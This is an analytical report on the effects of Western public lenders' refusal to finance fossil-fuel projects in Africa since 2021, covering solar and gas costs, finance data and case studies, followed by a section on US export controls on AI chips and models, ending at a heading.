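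*Pipe Dreams*, published in May 2026 by Oil Change International and Adow's group, Power Shift Africa, covers 13 African producers and concludes that decades of extraction failed to reduce poverty or drive growth. At the launch in Nairobi, Adow said that Africans had heard for decades that oil and gas would bring "prosperity, jobs, industrialisation, and development", The Star (2026) reported. Countries such as Nigeria do have a poor record, but it does not show how they would have fared without oil, or whether corruption and bad policy did the damage. Because it is a record of extraction, it counts heavily against a loan for an export terminal but much less against one for a power plant in Lagos.

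### Fuel, power lines and diesel generators

Maria Pastukhova argued that rural Nigerians and Senegalese mostly lack power lines, not fuel. Those who can afford it run diesel generators. Replacing these with gas power would be slow and expensive, she told Climate Home News, because a government must build the power station, then high-voltage lines, then local wires to each village. The African Coal Network, a campaign coalition, makes the same argument and favours mini-grids, which connect a village to its own small power source.

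The argument also applies to large solar farms, which need transmission lines too. It favors small local systems, which Africans are buying quickly. Ember, an energy think tank, and the African Tech Futures Lab used Chinese export records to estimate that Africans would install 17 gigawatts of solar in 2026, up from 12 in 2025. About three-quarters of recent additions were small systems that official statistics often miss, according to Down To Earth's *Africa's solar boom is bigger than official statistics reveal*. Sxcoal's *Africa solar installations to hit record 17 GW in 2026, Ember* reported that a year's installations would generate about 23 terawatt-hours a year. That is roughly a tenth of what sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa consumes, though the new panels are spread over the whole continent.

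In Nigeria these systems mostly compete with diesel. The government removed a fuel subsidy in 2023, and diesel rose from 750 naira a litre early that year to more than 1,600 by mid-2024. A complete solar system with a battery now pays for itself in 18 to 36 months, according to the Payne Institute's *Africa's Solar Inflection Point*. A shop owner with a generator therefore has good reason to buy panels whatever happens to gas finance. A steelworks or a family that cannot afford a panel does not have that option.

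### What solar with batteries costs

Battery storage was still expensive when Osinbajo wrote in 2021 that Nigerians could not wait for cheaper batteries. The installed cost of a large battery fell by nearly 30% in 2025 alone, to about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). The report was written for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables. Meanwhile, new gas plants have become more expensive. A shortage of turbines, partly due to demand from data centres, roughly doubled the cost of building an efficient plant in the United States, to $2,400 per kilowatt.

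In a separate study, IRENA (2026) modelled the cost of supplying constant power from solar panels and batteries. The model sizes the panels and batteries to meet 95% of demand over a year, so another source must supply the rest. The study covers sites with strong sunshine, including one in South Africa's North West province.

| New power source | Cost per megawatt-hour, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Solar alone, good sites | $29–39 |
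| Solar with batteries, 95% of constant demand, similar sites | $65–82 |
| Wind, solar and batteries, 95% of constant demand, a windy site in Namibia | $60 |
| Gas, where the fuel is cheap | $50–60 |
| Gas, where the fuel is expensive (Italy, Germany, Japan) | about $100 |

Solar with batteries is therefore cheaper than gas in a country that imports expensive fuel, but may still be more expensive in one with cheap gas of its own. None of the gas figures comes from an African country. Nigeria's would probably be closer to the lower figure if its plants could get gas reliably.

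The figures also depend heavily on interest rates. The Al Dhafra complex in Abu Dhabi will use 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a steady gigawatt. IRENA estimates that its power will cost about $70 per megawatt-hour, based on construction costs of $5.94 billion repaid over 20 years at 5%. About $54 of the $70 goes to those repayments. But in *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives*, IRENA assumed that capital costs 12% in Africa, compared with 3.8% in Europe. At 12%, the repayments on a plant like Al Dhafra would be about $91 per megawatt-hour, and its power would cost about $106.

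Higher borrowing costs also raise the price of gas power, but by less, because fuel makes up much of that price. For a $2,400-per-kilowatt gas plant that runs 80% of the time, raising the cost of borrowing from 5% to 12% adds about $18 per megawatt-hour, half of what it adds at the Al Dhafra solar plant. The defenders' claim that solar is cheaper therefore depends on the long, low-interest loans that development banks exist to provide. The claim is likely to come true in much of Africa if a bank that refuses gas also lends generously for solar, but without those loans the borrower may get neither kind of plant.

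### Whether Africans can skip gas

Campaigners often say that Africa can "leapfrog" gas, much as millions of Africans bought mobile phones without ever having a landline. In 2021, a spokesperson for Sustainable Energy for All, a UN-affiliated organisation led by the Nigerian electricity expert Damilola Ogunbiyi, told Climate Home News that leapfrogging might be "highly desirable" but that chances to do it were "not widespread or immediate". The organisation saw a role for gas in some sectors for a limited time, including balancing solar and wind on the grid. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2022), an African governance foundation, contrasted Ethiopia, which has rivers and underground heat that can supply steady power, with Nigeria, which depends heavily on oil and gas.

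The African Development Bank made a similar case in May 2025, when campaigners at its annual meetings in Abidjan asked it to stop financing gas. They also wanted gas kept out of Mission 300, its plan with the World Bank to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. Wale Shonibare, a director in the bank's energy department, told Climate Home News that Chad's grid could carry only about 150 megawatts. That is around 7 watts for each of the country's roughly 20 million people, enough for one LED bulb. Shonibare said that more than 30 megawatts of renewables would destabilise the grid, so Chad also needed gas or hydropower. He said the bank had given up coal but would still finance other fossil fuels where it could show they were the best and cheapest option.

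Batteries weaken his example because they can store solar power at noon, release it in the evening and respond to a sudden drop in supply faster than a gas turbine. They are much less useful through a week of dust or cloud, and Chad would still need someone to pay for them. His argument for some gas is reasonable for a small, weak grid, but it becomes less so each year.

The need to steady electricity grids does not explain all of the African Development Bank's lending. Charles Nyirahuku, the bank's chief gas officer, said in October 2025 that it concentrated on gas for electricity and that domestic use was "very very critical" (Engineering News, *Gas projects in Africa need to be bankable, says the AfDB*, 2025). But the bank has put more than $550 million into liquefied natural gas projects in Mozambique since 2020, according to Hounkannou and Mokgonyana in *The AfDB is sinking billions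 into a violent Mozambique fossil gas project*. Companies liquefy gas to ship it, mostly to foreign buyers, which does not help steady the grid in a country like Chad.

Rajneesh Bhuee of Recourse, a campaign group, went too far in the other direction when she told Climate Home News that no African country that had invested in gas was using it at home. Egypt and Algeria burn a great deal of their own gas, and Nigeria generates most of its grid electricity from gas. Recourse also found that the bank had approved no fossil-fuel projects in 2024.

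### The harm from warming

Africans already report damage from a changing climate. *Adapting to a changing climate* (Ntodwa, Lekalake and Krönke, 2025) draws on 50,961 face-to-face interviews in 38 countries by Afrobarometer, an African survey network. Half the respondents said droughts or crop failures had become more severe where they lived over the past decade. Nearly a fifth said they or their family had moved in the past five years because of changing weather, though some of those moves may have been short or temporary. Daley cited an African Development Bank estimate that climate change was costing Africa 5% to 15% of its annual growth in income per person.

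These losses come from the whole world's emissions, and tripling the region's electricity with gas would increase those emissions by only about half a percent. Refusing to finance that gas would therefore protect Africans very little. The cutoff's defenders have a stronger argument if the exemption spreads. A lender that makes an exception for Nigeria will find it hard to refuse Pakistan or Bangladesh, and the combined emissions of all the poorer countries that want gas would be much larger than Africa's.

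Defenders also respond to the charge of unfairness. Oil Change International (2023) argued that rich countries must phase out their own production "first and fastest" and pay for much of the transition elsewhere, but that every country must stop expanding gas now. Daley cited a similar timetable, under which rich producers such as Norway and the United States would cut oil and gas output by 74% by 2030 and end it by 2034. The poorest producers, such as Mozambique, would cut theirs by 14% by 2030 and end it by 2050. This gives the poorest producers sixteen more years, but a country that has barely started producing gains little from being allowed to stop slowly. African leaders therefore ask for the restrictions to start later, as well as for production to end later.

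Both sides can cite the International Energy Agency. An opinion article in Common Dreams, an American news site, pointed out that the agency's recommended pathway includes no new oil and gas fields beyond those committed to by 2021. But in 2022 the agency also said that Africa's industrialisation would rely partly on its undeveloped gas, according to *Africa claims leadership role in global climate fight* (Mills, 2023).

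### Kenya and the Nairobi Declaration

Kenya was one of the ten countries that asked for support for gas in May 2022, but William Ruto, who became its president that September, soon began to promote renewables. A year later he hosted the first Africa Climate Summit in Nairobi, where he said that renewable energy could drive development as strongly as oil and gas. The Nairobi Declaration, which African leaders adopted there, called for at least 300 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030, up from 56 in 2022. They put the cost at $600 billion, which would require a tenfold increase in investment. According to the declaration, Africa had about 40% of the world's renewable energy resources but had received only 2% of the $3 trillion invested in renewables over the previous decade.

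Most of the declaration's demands concern money: debt relief, a ten-year pause on interest payments, cheaper loans and a global carbon tax that would cover trade in fossil fuels. On fossil fuels, it contains little more than a promise to uphold existing commitments on "phasing down unabated coal power" and ending inefficient subsidies. It does not call for an end to oil or gas production. Several Nigerian and pan-African groups complained to the African Union about this omission, according to Ibeh's *Shun Fossil Fuel Projects, CSOs Task African Govts*. They also asked governments to meet African consumers' needs before those of wealthy countries.

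Ruto therefore only partly supports the cutoff. Mills reported that Kenya still planned to develop its oil and gas, though not as a priority. Ruto also had an easier choice than most leaders, since Kenya already gets most of its electricity from geothermal, hydro and wind power. Daily Trust reported that heads of state from several countries that were expanding oil and gas, including Nigeria, stayed away from Nairobi. Dahiru told the paper that using gas was "a matter of survival" for Nigeria.

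### Who speaks for Africans

Governments with gas to sell have been the loudest critics of the cutoff, but they do not speak for all African officials. The climate negotiators, for example, resisted the African Union's pro-gas position. Countries that import fuel also have different interests. Eight of the twelve countries that spend more than 10% of national income on fossil-fuel imports are African, according to Power Shift Africa's *Pipe Dreams*, and the war in Iran raised their bills. Fuel importers stand to gain from cheap solar power, though some are not relying on it alone. Zambia, which signed the Glasgow Statement, made a $1.5 billion deal with China in May 2026 for solar, wind and coal projects of 300 megawatts each, Newsday reported.

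The campaigners are not elected, and they work closely with foreign allies. Daley is at the University of Sussex in England, and Oil Change International is based in Washington. Their opponents have foreign backers too, since European and American companies own much of the gas business in Africa. These facts don't show which side is right, but they are reasons to ask ordinary Africans what they think.

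Surveys give campaigners some support. Afrobarometer's *Earth Day* found that 68% of respondents in 28 countries wanted more funding for wind and solar power even if it made electricity more expensive. HSRC's *A fair way to go* found that over 60% of South Africans surveyed in 2023 approved in principle of switching from coal to renewables. Ntodwa and colleagues reported that 73% wanted their own government to act on climate change despite the cost, but that figure covers only the 43% of respondents who had heard of climate change and knew that human activity contributes to it. Supporters in that group make up about 31% of everyone interviewed. In Nigeria, the country with most at stake over gas, only 27% had heard of climate change.

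Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. Blimpo and Johansson (2025), in *The Economy or Climate?*, compared two results from an Afrobarometer survey of 39 countries. When people could name any priority, 77% named an economic problem and 1% named climate change. When they had to choose between jobs and the environment, the two tied at 46%. Blimpo and Johansson trust the open question more, because offering an option can make it seem more urgent. Their warning is sound, though Johansson works for the Energy for Growth Hub, which was founded by Todd Moss, the critic of the cutoff. But people who put jobs first have not said whether they think gas or solar power would create more of them.

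The closest evidence on that choice is a survey of three countries, including Nigeria and Senegal, published by HOMEF, a Nigerian environmental group. Respondents viewed almost every energy source favourably, including oil and gas, but liked solar power more. The published findings do not cover whether foreign lenders should refuse to finance gas.

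## What the cutoff did to finance and power supply

Western public lenders finance far less coal, oil and gas abroad than they did before 2021. It is harder to tell whether Africans have less energy as a result. That depends on how much of the money would have reached Africa, whether other lenders stepped in, and whether the projects would have succeeded with funding.

### What the signatories stopped financing

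*Holding Course, Missing Speed* (2025) gives the fullest count of energy finance from the European Investment Bank (EIB) and the high-income governments that signed the Glasgow Statement in 2021. Jones, Urazova and colleagues, who wrote it, support the pledge and work for IISD, Oil Change International and Friends of the Earth US. They drew on Oil Change International's database of more than 15,000 transactions. Their totals cover loans, grants, equity, guarantees and insurance, and are probably too low because many agencies publish little.

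From 2019 to 2021 these lenders put between $15.7 billion and $20.7 billion a year into fossil fuels abroad. By 2024 the figure had fallen by more than 70%, to $4.4 billion. The range is wide because Canada's export credit agency did not report how much of its oil and gas finance went abroad. The fall continued after the United States left the pledge in February 2025. The same three groups found that the remaining members provided $3.3 billion in 2025, about a quarter of their earlier average (Bosshard 2026, *Export credit agencies are moving away from fossil fuels*).

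It is uncertain how much of this the pledge caused. Jones and colleagues compared the same lenders before and after, without a comparison group of similar governments that had not signed, and one large project can distort a year's total. They also found that fossil finance fell even among signatories whose written policies fell short of the pledge. They attribute this to the pledge's influence, but something else may have been reducing this lending everywhere. Still, ten of the 17 high-income signatories had policies that fully matched the pledge, and those rules probably stopped some fossil finance.

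The deals that broke the pledge support one of the African complaints. In 2023 and 2024, the United States and six other signatories provided about $10.9 billion in finance that Jones and colleagues count as violations. German public lenders made 12 fossil-fuel deals worth more than $1.8 billion, and eight of them, worth over $1 billion, were apparently meant to secure liquefied gas for Germany. By contrast, Belgium's only fossil-fuel finance in those years was a $7,700 grant for a clean cooking project in Ghana, which the pledge allowed.

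Worldwide, private investors have not retreated from fossil fuels along with governments, although Oil Change International had expected them to. TerraDaily's *Banks ramped up fossil fuel investment in 2025* reports that, according to a coalition of campaign groups, 65 large banks provided $906 billion to fossil-fuel companies in 2025, 8% more than in 2024. That total is more than fifty times what the signatories withdrew, so investors could have retreated from African projects without a noticeable effect on it.

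### How much clean finance took its place

The signatories had also promised to prioritize clean energy. Their clean finance reached $24.8 billion in 2024, only $3.2 billion above the average for 2019 to 2021. Jones and colleagues conclude that less than a fifth of the money taken from fossil fuels went to clean energy. That assumes fossil finance fell by $16.3 billion, the top of their range, and the share rises to 28% at the bottom of the range, $11.3 billion. Bosshard puts the share at 42% for 2025, apparently excluding the United States.

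Only a quarter of the members' clean finance went to developing countries, Bosshard reports. The EIB, which lends mainly within the European Union, supplied $10.8 billion of the 2024 total. A wider group of lenders, the G20 countries and the multilateral development banks, provided an average of $52.7 billion a year for clean energy and $36.3 billion for fossil fuels from 2023 to 2025, according to Fox (2026), *New Data Shows US is Worst International Public Financier of Fossil Fuels*. This was the first three-year period in which clean energy received more than fossil fuels, but only 2% of the clean finance went to low-income countries.

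Better evidence on Africa comes from data that IRENA and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collect on public finance for energy in developing countries. The averages below are based on yearly commitments, in 2023 prices, from *International Public Financial Flows to Developing Countries in Support of Clean Energy*, a chapter in the 2026 edition of Tracking SDG7.

| Average commitments, $ billion a year | 2010–16 | 2019–21 | 2022–24 |
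|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy, sub-Saharan Africa | 4.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Clean energy, all developing countries | 17.0 | 14.6 | 22.8 |
| Other energy (mainly fossil and nuclear), all developing countries | 9.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Clean finance for sub-Saharan Africa rose by more than half after 2021, which supports the defenders of the cutoff. But the region's population has grown by more than a quarter since the early 2010s, so the recent average is about $5 per person a year, roughly the same as it was then. The funding also varies sharply from year to year. Between 2023 and 2024, commitments to the region fell from $7.2 billion to $5.0 billion, slightly below the 2021 level, and Nigeria dropped from fifth-largest recipient in the world to outside the top fifty.

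The last row of the table fits neither side's argument well. Public finance for fossil and nuclear energy in developing countries had already fallen by about two-thirds before the Glasgow summit, and barely changed after it. The World Bank's coal limits of 2010 and 2013 may have contributed to the earlier fall, but the Glasgow Statement came too late to do so. The signatories' fossil finance before the pledge was several times larger than the total in that row for the same years. The two datasets define energy finance differently and miss different deals, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a reliable figure. But the gap suggests that much of the fossil finance the signatories gave up would have gone to oil and gas fields, export terminals and projects in richer countries rather than to power plants in poor ones.

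All these figures are commitments. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, matched commitments to payments and found that developed countries paid out $60.4 billion in 2024, compared with the $101.6 billion of public climate finance in the official count. Some of the gap arises because lenders pay for a power project over several years, and some of it is money that may never be paid.

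Future clean finance is also in doubt. Development aid fell 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and the United States accounted for 70% of the fall, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). Gabbatiss (2026) calculates in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that new public pledges of climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026. Development banks have so far increased their climate finance, which reached a record $163 billion in 2025. EIB's *Multilateral development banks increase climate finance to record USD163 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that $103 billion of this went to low- and middle-income countries, including spending on adapting to climate change as well as on energy.

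### Whether China or others filled the gap

Total public finance for fossil energy in developing countries fell, even with Chinese money included, according to Tracking SDG7. This suggests that Chinese and other state lenders did not replace Western finance on a large scale, although many people had expected China to. In sub-Saharan Africa, China supplied 16% of the public finance for clean energy in 2024, more than Germany did.

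Lending by development banks followed the same pattern. In Cell Reports Sustainability's *Editor's pick* (2026), Carlos Simão Ferreira and Florian Egli discuss a study of 1,230 investments in electricity generation by all ten major multilateral development banks from 2006 to 2020. Renewables rose from about 40% of the banks' generation finance in 2006–2010 to more than 80% in 2016–2020. But total generation finance fell after peaking around 2010, because renewable lending did not grow enough to replace the lost fossil lending. Low-income countries received comparatively little.

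Two of the ten banks, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank, were new institutions headquartered in China. Their portfolios were almost entirely renewable from the start, although they could have built a business financing the coal and gas plants that older banks refused.

China's lending also shrank. Researchers at Boston University estimate that Chinese loans to African governments and state companies fell from more than $28 billion in 2016 to less than $5 billion in 2023. African borrowers therefore lost money from two sources at about the same time. The fall in Chinese lending was the larger loss, though it affected roads, railways and much else besides energy.

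These totals don't show whether a particular plant found another lender, and some did. Zambia's 2026 deal with China includes coal power, despite China's earlier promise to stop financing it abroad. Other replacement finance came from Switzerland, which had signed the pledge. Its export credit agency has given provisional or final approval to ten gas-fired power projects since the start of 2023, according to Bosshard. They include one in Senegal, approved in 2026, and one in Côte d'Ivoire. Siemens asked Sweden's export credit agency to support a gas project in Sierra Leone, but withdrew the request shortly before a decision. Bosshard presumes the agency would have refused.

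There was therefore no general substitute for the lenders that left, though a country could still find public backing for a project that suited a Swiss turbine exporter.

### The coal exception that nobody used

Todd Moss, the American critic of the cutoff, argues that the exceptions lenders keep for poor countries tend to disappear in practice. His evidence, in the Center for Global Development's *The DFC, World Bank, and How a Nuanced Compromise on Gas Financing*, is that the World Bank financed no coal plants after Medupi, even though its rules still allowed them in rare cases.

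Kosovo seemed to be the rare case the exception was meant for. It was one of the poorest places in Europe, was still recovering from war, and had only two power stations, both old. In 2006 it asked the World Bank to support one medium-sized coal plant, and the first analysis found that the project met the criteria for help. After twelve years of reviews, some of them opaque, the Bank's president announced in 2018 that it would not take part. When Moss wrote in 2021, Kosovo still had the same two power stations and severe power shortages.

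Moss, who does not favour development finance for new coal, describes two ways a project can fail even when the rules permit it. In what he calls "ban by red tape", a lender requires separate studies of a project's environmental effects, benefits, commercial prospects and alternatives, which can delay the project until it no longer makes sense. Developers who foresee years of this don't apply. In "ban by disincentives", the lender's own staff avoid the project. A World Bank project needs support from several teams, and staff who think a gas plant will harm their chances of promotion will work on something else. Power developers told Moss that the US government's development lender was telling them not to bring new gas projects because "the White House won't like it".

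Kosovo's case is less clear-cut than Moss suggests. Under the Bank's rules coal had to be the cheapest option, and in 2018 its president said that renewables had become cheaper. If he was right, the Bank applied its rule correctly. But that does not excuse the twelve years in which Kosovo got neither a coal plant nor an adequate substitute. The price of solar power fell enormously in that time, and Kosovo would have been better off if the Bank had refused in 2008.

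The self-censorship Moss describes is hard to test because a project that nobody proposes leaves no record. An absence of coal projects could also mean that few poor countries had a good case for one, or that they preferred Chinese finance, which was available for coal until 2021.

The exception for gas has not disappeared entirely. The largest fossil-fuel commitment that Tracking SDG7 describes for 2024 was an $872 million loan for a gas-fired power plant. But the plant is in Vietnam, which is no longer poor enough to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans. Nigeria was also among the top three recipients of fossil-fuel finance that year, but its $294 million supported reforms to government revenue, not a power station.

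### Mozambique's liquefied gas

Two large African projects show what happened when some lenders left and others stayed. The first, Mozambique LNG, is a $20 billion project led by the French company TotalEnergies to liquefy offshore gas in the northern province of Cabo Delgado, mostly for buyers in Asia and Europe. In 2020 it secured about $15 billion in debt from export credit agencies, commercial banks and the African Development Bank. The Glasgow Statement covers only new support, so it did not oblige any of these lenders to leave.

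An insurgency caused the interruption. Islamist fighters attacked the nearby town of Palma in March 2021, and TotalEnergies withdrew its staff and did not lift its formal suspension of the project until November 2025. Construction stopped for more than four years even though Mozambique had the finance.

In 2025 the US Export-Import Bank, an export credit agency, renewed its $4.7 billion of support, while the British and Dutch agencies withdrew at the end of the year. The US commitment alone was larger than all the fossil-fuel finance that the remaining Glasgow signatories provided abroad that year. Britain, which had offered about $1.15 billion, said the risks had increased since 2020. There were also allegations that Mozambican soldiers protecting the site had killed civilians, and Fox notes an investigation into possible war crimes.

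The withdrawal did not stop the project. Its owners said they would cover the British and Dutch share, roughly a tenth of the outside finance, with their own money. TotalEnergies announced a full restart in January 2026 and plans to ship the first gas in 2029. Even if the project had stopped, few Mozambicans would have lost electricity, since most of the gas is for export. The country would have lost some future government income, which is a benefit, but a much less certain one than a power plant would provide.

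### The Uganda–Tanzania pipeline

The East African Crude Oil Pipeline is designed to carry oil 1,443 kilometres from western Uganda to the Tanzanian port of Tanga. The pipe needs heating along its whole length because Ugandan crude is waxy and sets at normal temperatures. TotalEnergies owns 62% of the pipeline company, the state oil companies of Uganda and Tanzania own 15% each, and China's state-owned CNOOC owns 8%.

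Campaigners persuaded many Western banks and insurers not to finance or insure the project, citing emissions, the displacement of farmers and the risk of spills. This was mostly a private boycott, so it is evidence about the campaigners' wider strategy more than about the cutoff. The owners paid for much of the early construction themselves. In March 2025 they announced the first outside loans, from the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank), South Africa's Standard Bank, the Ugandan subsidiaries of Standard Bank and Kenya's KCB, and an Islamic development lender based in Saudi Arabia. Chinese state lenders, which Uganda had long expected to supply much of the debt, were not in that first group.

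By the end of 2025 the pipeline was about three-quarters built, and its owners planned the first exports for 2026. The boycott probably made construction slower and more expensive, since African commercial banks pay more to borrow than large Western ones do. But TotalEnergies could keep building with its own cash, which few companies building a power station for an African utility could do. A boycott or cutoff may therefore do more harm to projects that help poor people than to the large export projects that campaigners most dislike.

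### Reversals since 2025

Fox reports that US public lenders increased their fossil-fuel finance abroad from $1.4 billion in 2024 to more than $8 billion in 2025, the most of any G20 country. Almost all of the 2025 money came from the Export-Import Bank, which put $2.5 million into clean energy that year.

African leaders had asked for an end to the cutoff, but the way it ended was far from what Osinbajo had in mind. More than half the American money went to one export terminal in Mozambique. In the same year the Trump administration closed most of Power Africa, an American programme that had helped bring private investors into African electricity projects, including gas plants. The American government may have been less useful in 2025 than in 2021 to an African city that wanted help with a power station.

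The World Bank has changed more gradually. In April 2025 its president, Ajay Banga, promised support for gas. In June its board agreed to end a long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power, but could not agree on whether to resume financing gas extraction. In 2026 the Bank dropped its target of devoting 45% of its funding to climate finance, according to *Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2026). At the Bank's annual meetings in Bangkok that October, Banga described a continuing role for gas and called wind and solar a "top-up", according to *Climate and energy crises bite in Bangkok* (2026), a statement by The Big Shift Global, a coalition that campaigns against fossil-fuel finance.

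It is too early to see what this has done for African power supply. The Bank's main promise to the continent is its electrification plan, Mission 300, under which it reports 50 million connections so far. Wentland Muhatiah of the ACCESS Coalition, quoted by The Big Shift Global, complained that the Bank could not show how many of these came from new money and how many from existing projects under a new label. The complaint is fair, because the Bank has been lending for electricity in Africa for decades.

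Germany may be the next of the remaining signatories to loosen its rules. In August 2026 its government published a draft policy that would take it further from the pledge, according to Oil Change International's *Germany Continues to Breach International Climate Pledge, Increasing Outlier Status* (2026).

African oil producers have tried to build their own lender. In 2024 the African Petroleum Producers' Organization and Afreximbank agreed to set up an Africa Energy Bank, based in Abuja, Nigeria, with a planned initial capital of $5 billion. The founders hoped to open it in 2025 but missed that date, partly because member governments were slow to pay for their shares. The planned capital is barely more than the single American commitment to Mozambique, though a bank can lend several times its capital if investors trust it. Investors would probably charge it much higher interest than they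 charge the World Bank, whose rich shareholders stand behind its debts. The Africa Energy Bank could help to replace lost loans for oil and gas fields, which earn dollars within a few years. It is less likely to provide the cheap, 28-year credit that Eskom got for Medupi.

### Debts, unpaid bills and idle power stations

Public finance for fossil and nuclear energy in developing countries was about $6.6 billion a year lower in 2022–24 than in 2010–16. At $1,500 per kilowatt, the lost finance would have helped build roughly 1.8 gigawatts of gas plants a year in sub-Saharan Africa. This rough estimate assumes that a fifth of the money would have gone to the region, matching its share of clean finance, and that public lenders would have paid half the cost of each plant, much as they did at Medupi. Running 60% of the time, each year's new plants would generate about 9 terawatt-hours annually,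 or 4–5% of what the region outside South Africa consumes.

That would be a serious loss if it recurred every year. But the estimate leaves out the clean finance that arrived in the meantime, and it assumes that every plant would have had a buyer who could pay for its power, a steady supply of fuel and a working grid. Much of Africa lacked these before the cutoff.

Nigeria has around 13 gigawatts of power stations connected to its grid, most of them gas-fired, but usually gets only 4 or 5 gigawatts from them. Distribution companies collect too little from customers to pay the generators, which then can't pay for gas, and the transmission lines couldn't carry full output even if the plants produced it. Another gas plant would add little until these problems were fixed. Ghana, by contrast, signed too many contracts with private power companies in the 2010s, and in 2019 its finance minister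 said the country was paying more than $500 million a year for electricity it did not use.

Government debt stopped other projects. Zambia defaulted in 2020, Ghana in 2022 and Ethiopia in 2023, and a state in default can't give a lender the kind of guarantee that South Africa gave for Medupi. Interest rates rose steeply around the world in 2022, and so did the price of imported gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. These shocks came just as the Glasgow Statement took effect, so comparing African power investment before and after 2021 can't isolate the pledge's effect.

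The cutoff is most likely to have left people with less electricity where a utility paid its bills, had gas nearby and could not borrow elsewhere. Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal come closer to meeting these conditions than most countries in the region, but both have found some public backing for gas plants from a Swiss agency, even though the Swiss government had promised not to provide such backing.

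## Limits on AI chips and models that have reached poorer countries, and limits proposed

While a development bank can refuse only finance, a government that wants to limit AI abroad can withhold chips, rented time on chips in someone else's data centre, and the use of finished models. Since January 2025 the US government has issued restrictions on all three. The broadest restriction would have put every African country in a lower tier than America's closest allies, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply. A narrower one cut off users in every country for nineteen days.

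### Chips, rented compute and finished models

A ban on chip sales works slowly, because a country keeps the chips it already has and falls behind as others buy newer ones. Refusing a loan for a new power station similarly leaves existing stations running. Access to rented compute can end sooner, because the data centre's owner can close the customer's account, though the customer may keep any model it has already trained.

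The quickest limit to impose is refusing access to a finished model. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies, keep their most capable models on computers they control, and customers use them over the internet, so the companies can cut a customer off at once. Nobody can cut off users of an open-weight model this way, because its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with enough compute can run a copy.

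The US government's main tool is export controls, which require its permission to send listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. The law firm Steptoe calls chips, remote compute and models the "AI access triad". From October 2022 the controls focused on chips for China. Since November 2023 they have also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate, and the Commerce Department repeated this in guidance of May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Chinese-owned data centre in Nairobi therefore needs a licence for chips that a Kenyan-owned data centre can buy without one.

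### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It extended the chip controls worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier consisted of 18 allies, none of them African, whose buyers were largely exempt. They included Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The bottom tier held countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, and the controls on them stayed in place. The African countries in this tier included the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Somalia and Sudan. The middle tier held all other countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Poland and Israel.

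The rule counted chips in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares them with Nvidia's H100. Steptoe explains what buyers in the middle tier could do:

1. A buyer could order up to 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence, and the order did not count towards any national limit.
2. Larger orders counted towards a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country, which ran until 2027.
3. An agreement between a country's government and Washington could double that allowance.
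4. A company from a middle-tier country could seek special approval to exceed the cap, one country at a time. It could then buy up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027.
5. A cloud company from the top tier could seek a single approval covering many countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

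The legal text stated the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Mayer Brown (2025) gives the default allowance as 790 million TPP per country, or 49,924 H100s.

Every middle-tier country had the same default allowance, so Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, could buy no more than Mauritius, with just over one million. But few African countries were likely to reach the cap soon, because money and electricity would have limited them first. At about $31,000 a chip, the full 50,000 H100s would have cost roughly $1.6 billion. Judging by Steptoe's estimate for a larger group of chips, they would also have drawn about 30 megawatts before cooling, a fifth of what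 Chad's grid could carry in 2025. The cap might have mattered sooner to a country that hoped to host data centres for foreign customers.

The fifth provision would have affected who owned those data centres. Seven per cent of a very large American cloud company's compute could exceed 50,000 chips, so an African country could have hosted a big data centre, but most easily if a foreign company controlled it. A local rival would have needed its own approval and faced a fixed limit on its chips.

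The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published them, as with open-weight models. Steptoe put the cost of that much compute at about $70 million. A company that rented out chips could be liable for helping a customer break this requirement, so Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) advised such companies to ask customers whether they planned to take a trained model abroad.

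The Biden administration's stated purpose was national security and American leadership. The White House (2025) warned that hostile countries could use AI for cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". According to Steptoe, the ceilings for middle-tier companies were meant to keep their data centres at least a year behind those able to support the most advanced models. The administration therefore wanted poorer countries to use American AI without their companies catching up with the leaders.

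### The withdrawal in May 2025

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it with something simpler. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

Steptoe reports that Poland and Israel resented being placed in the middle tier, and that most critics feared the rule would push undecided countries towards China. Chip makers and cloud companies wanted the sales. African governments may also have resented their tier, but the objections Steptoe describes came from richer allies and from industry.

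The new administration preferred agreements with individual governments to a system of tiers. President Donald Trump was expected to announce large chip deals with G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, during a visit to the Gulf that month. The Diffusion Rule would have barred both orders, according to Steptoe. Negotiation suits countries with money to invest or something else the US government wants, and most African governments have less of either. But they did not need such a deal to buy chips, because the earlier controls had not applied to most of Africa.

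### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

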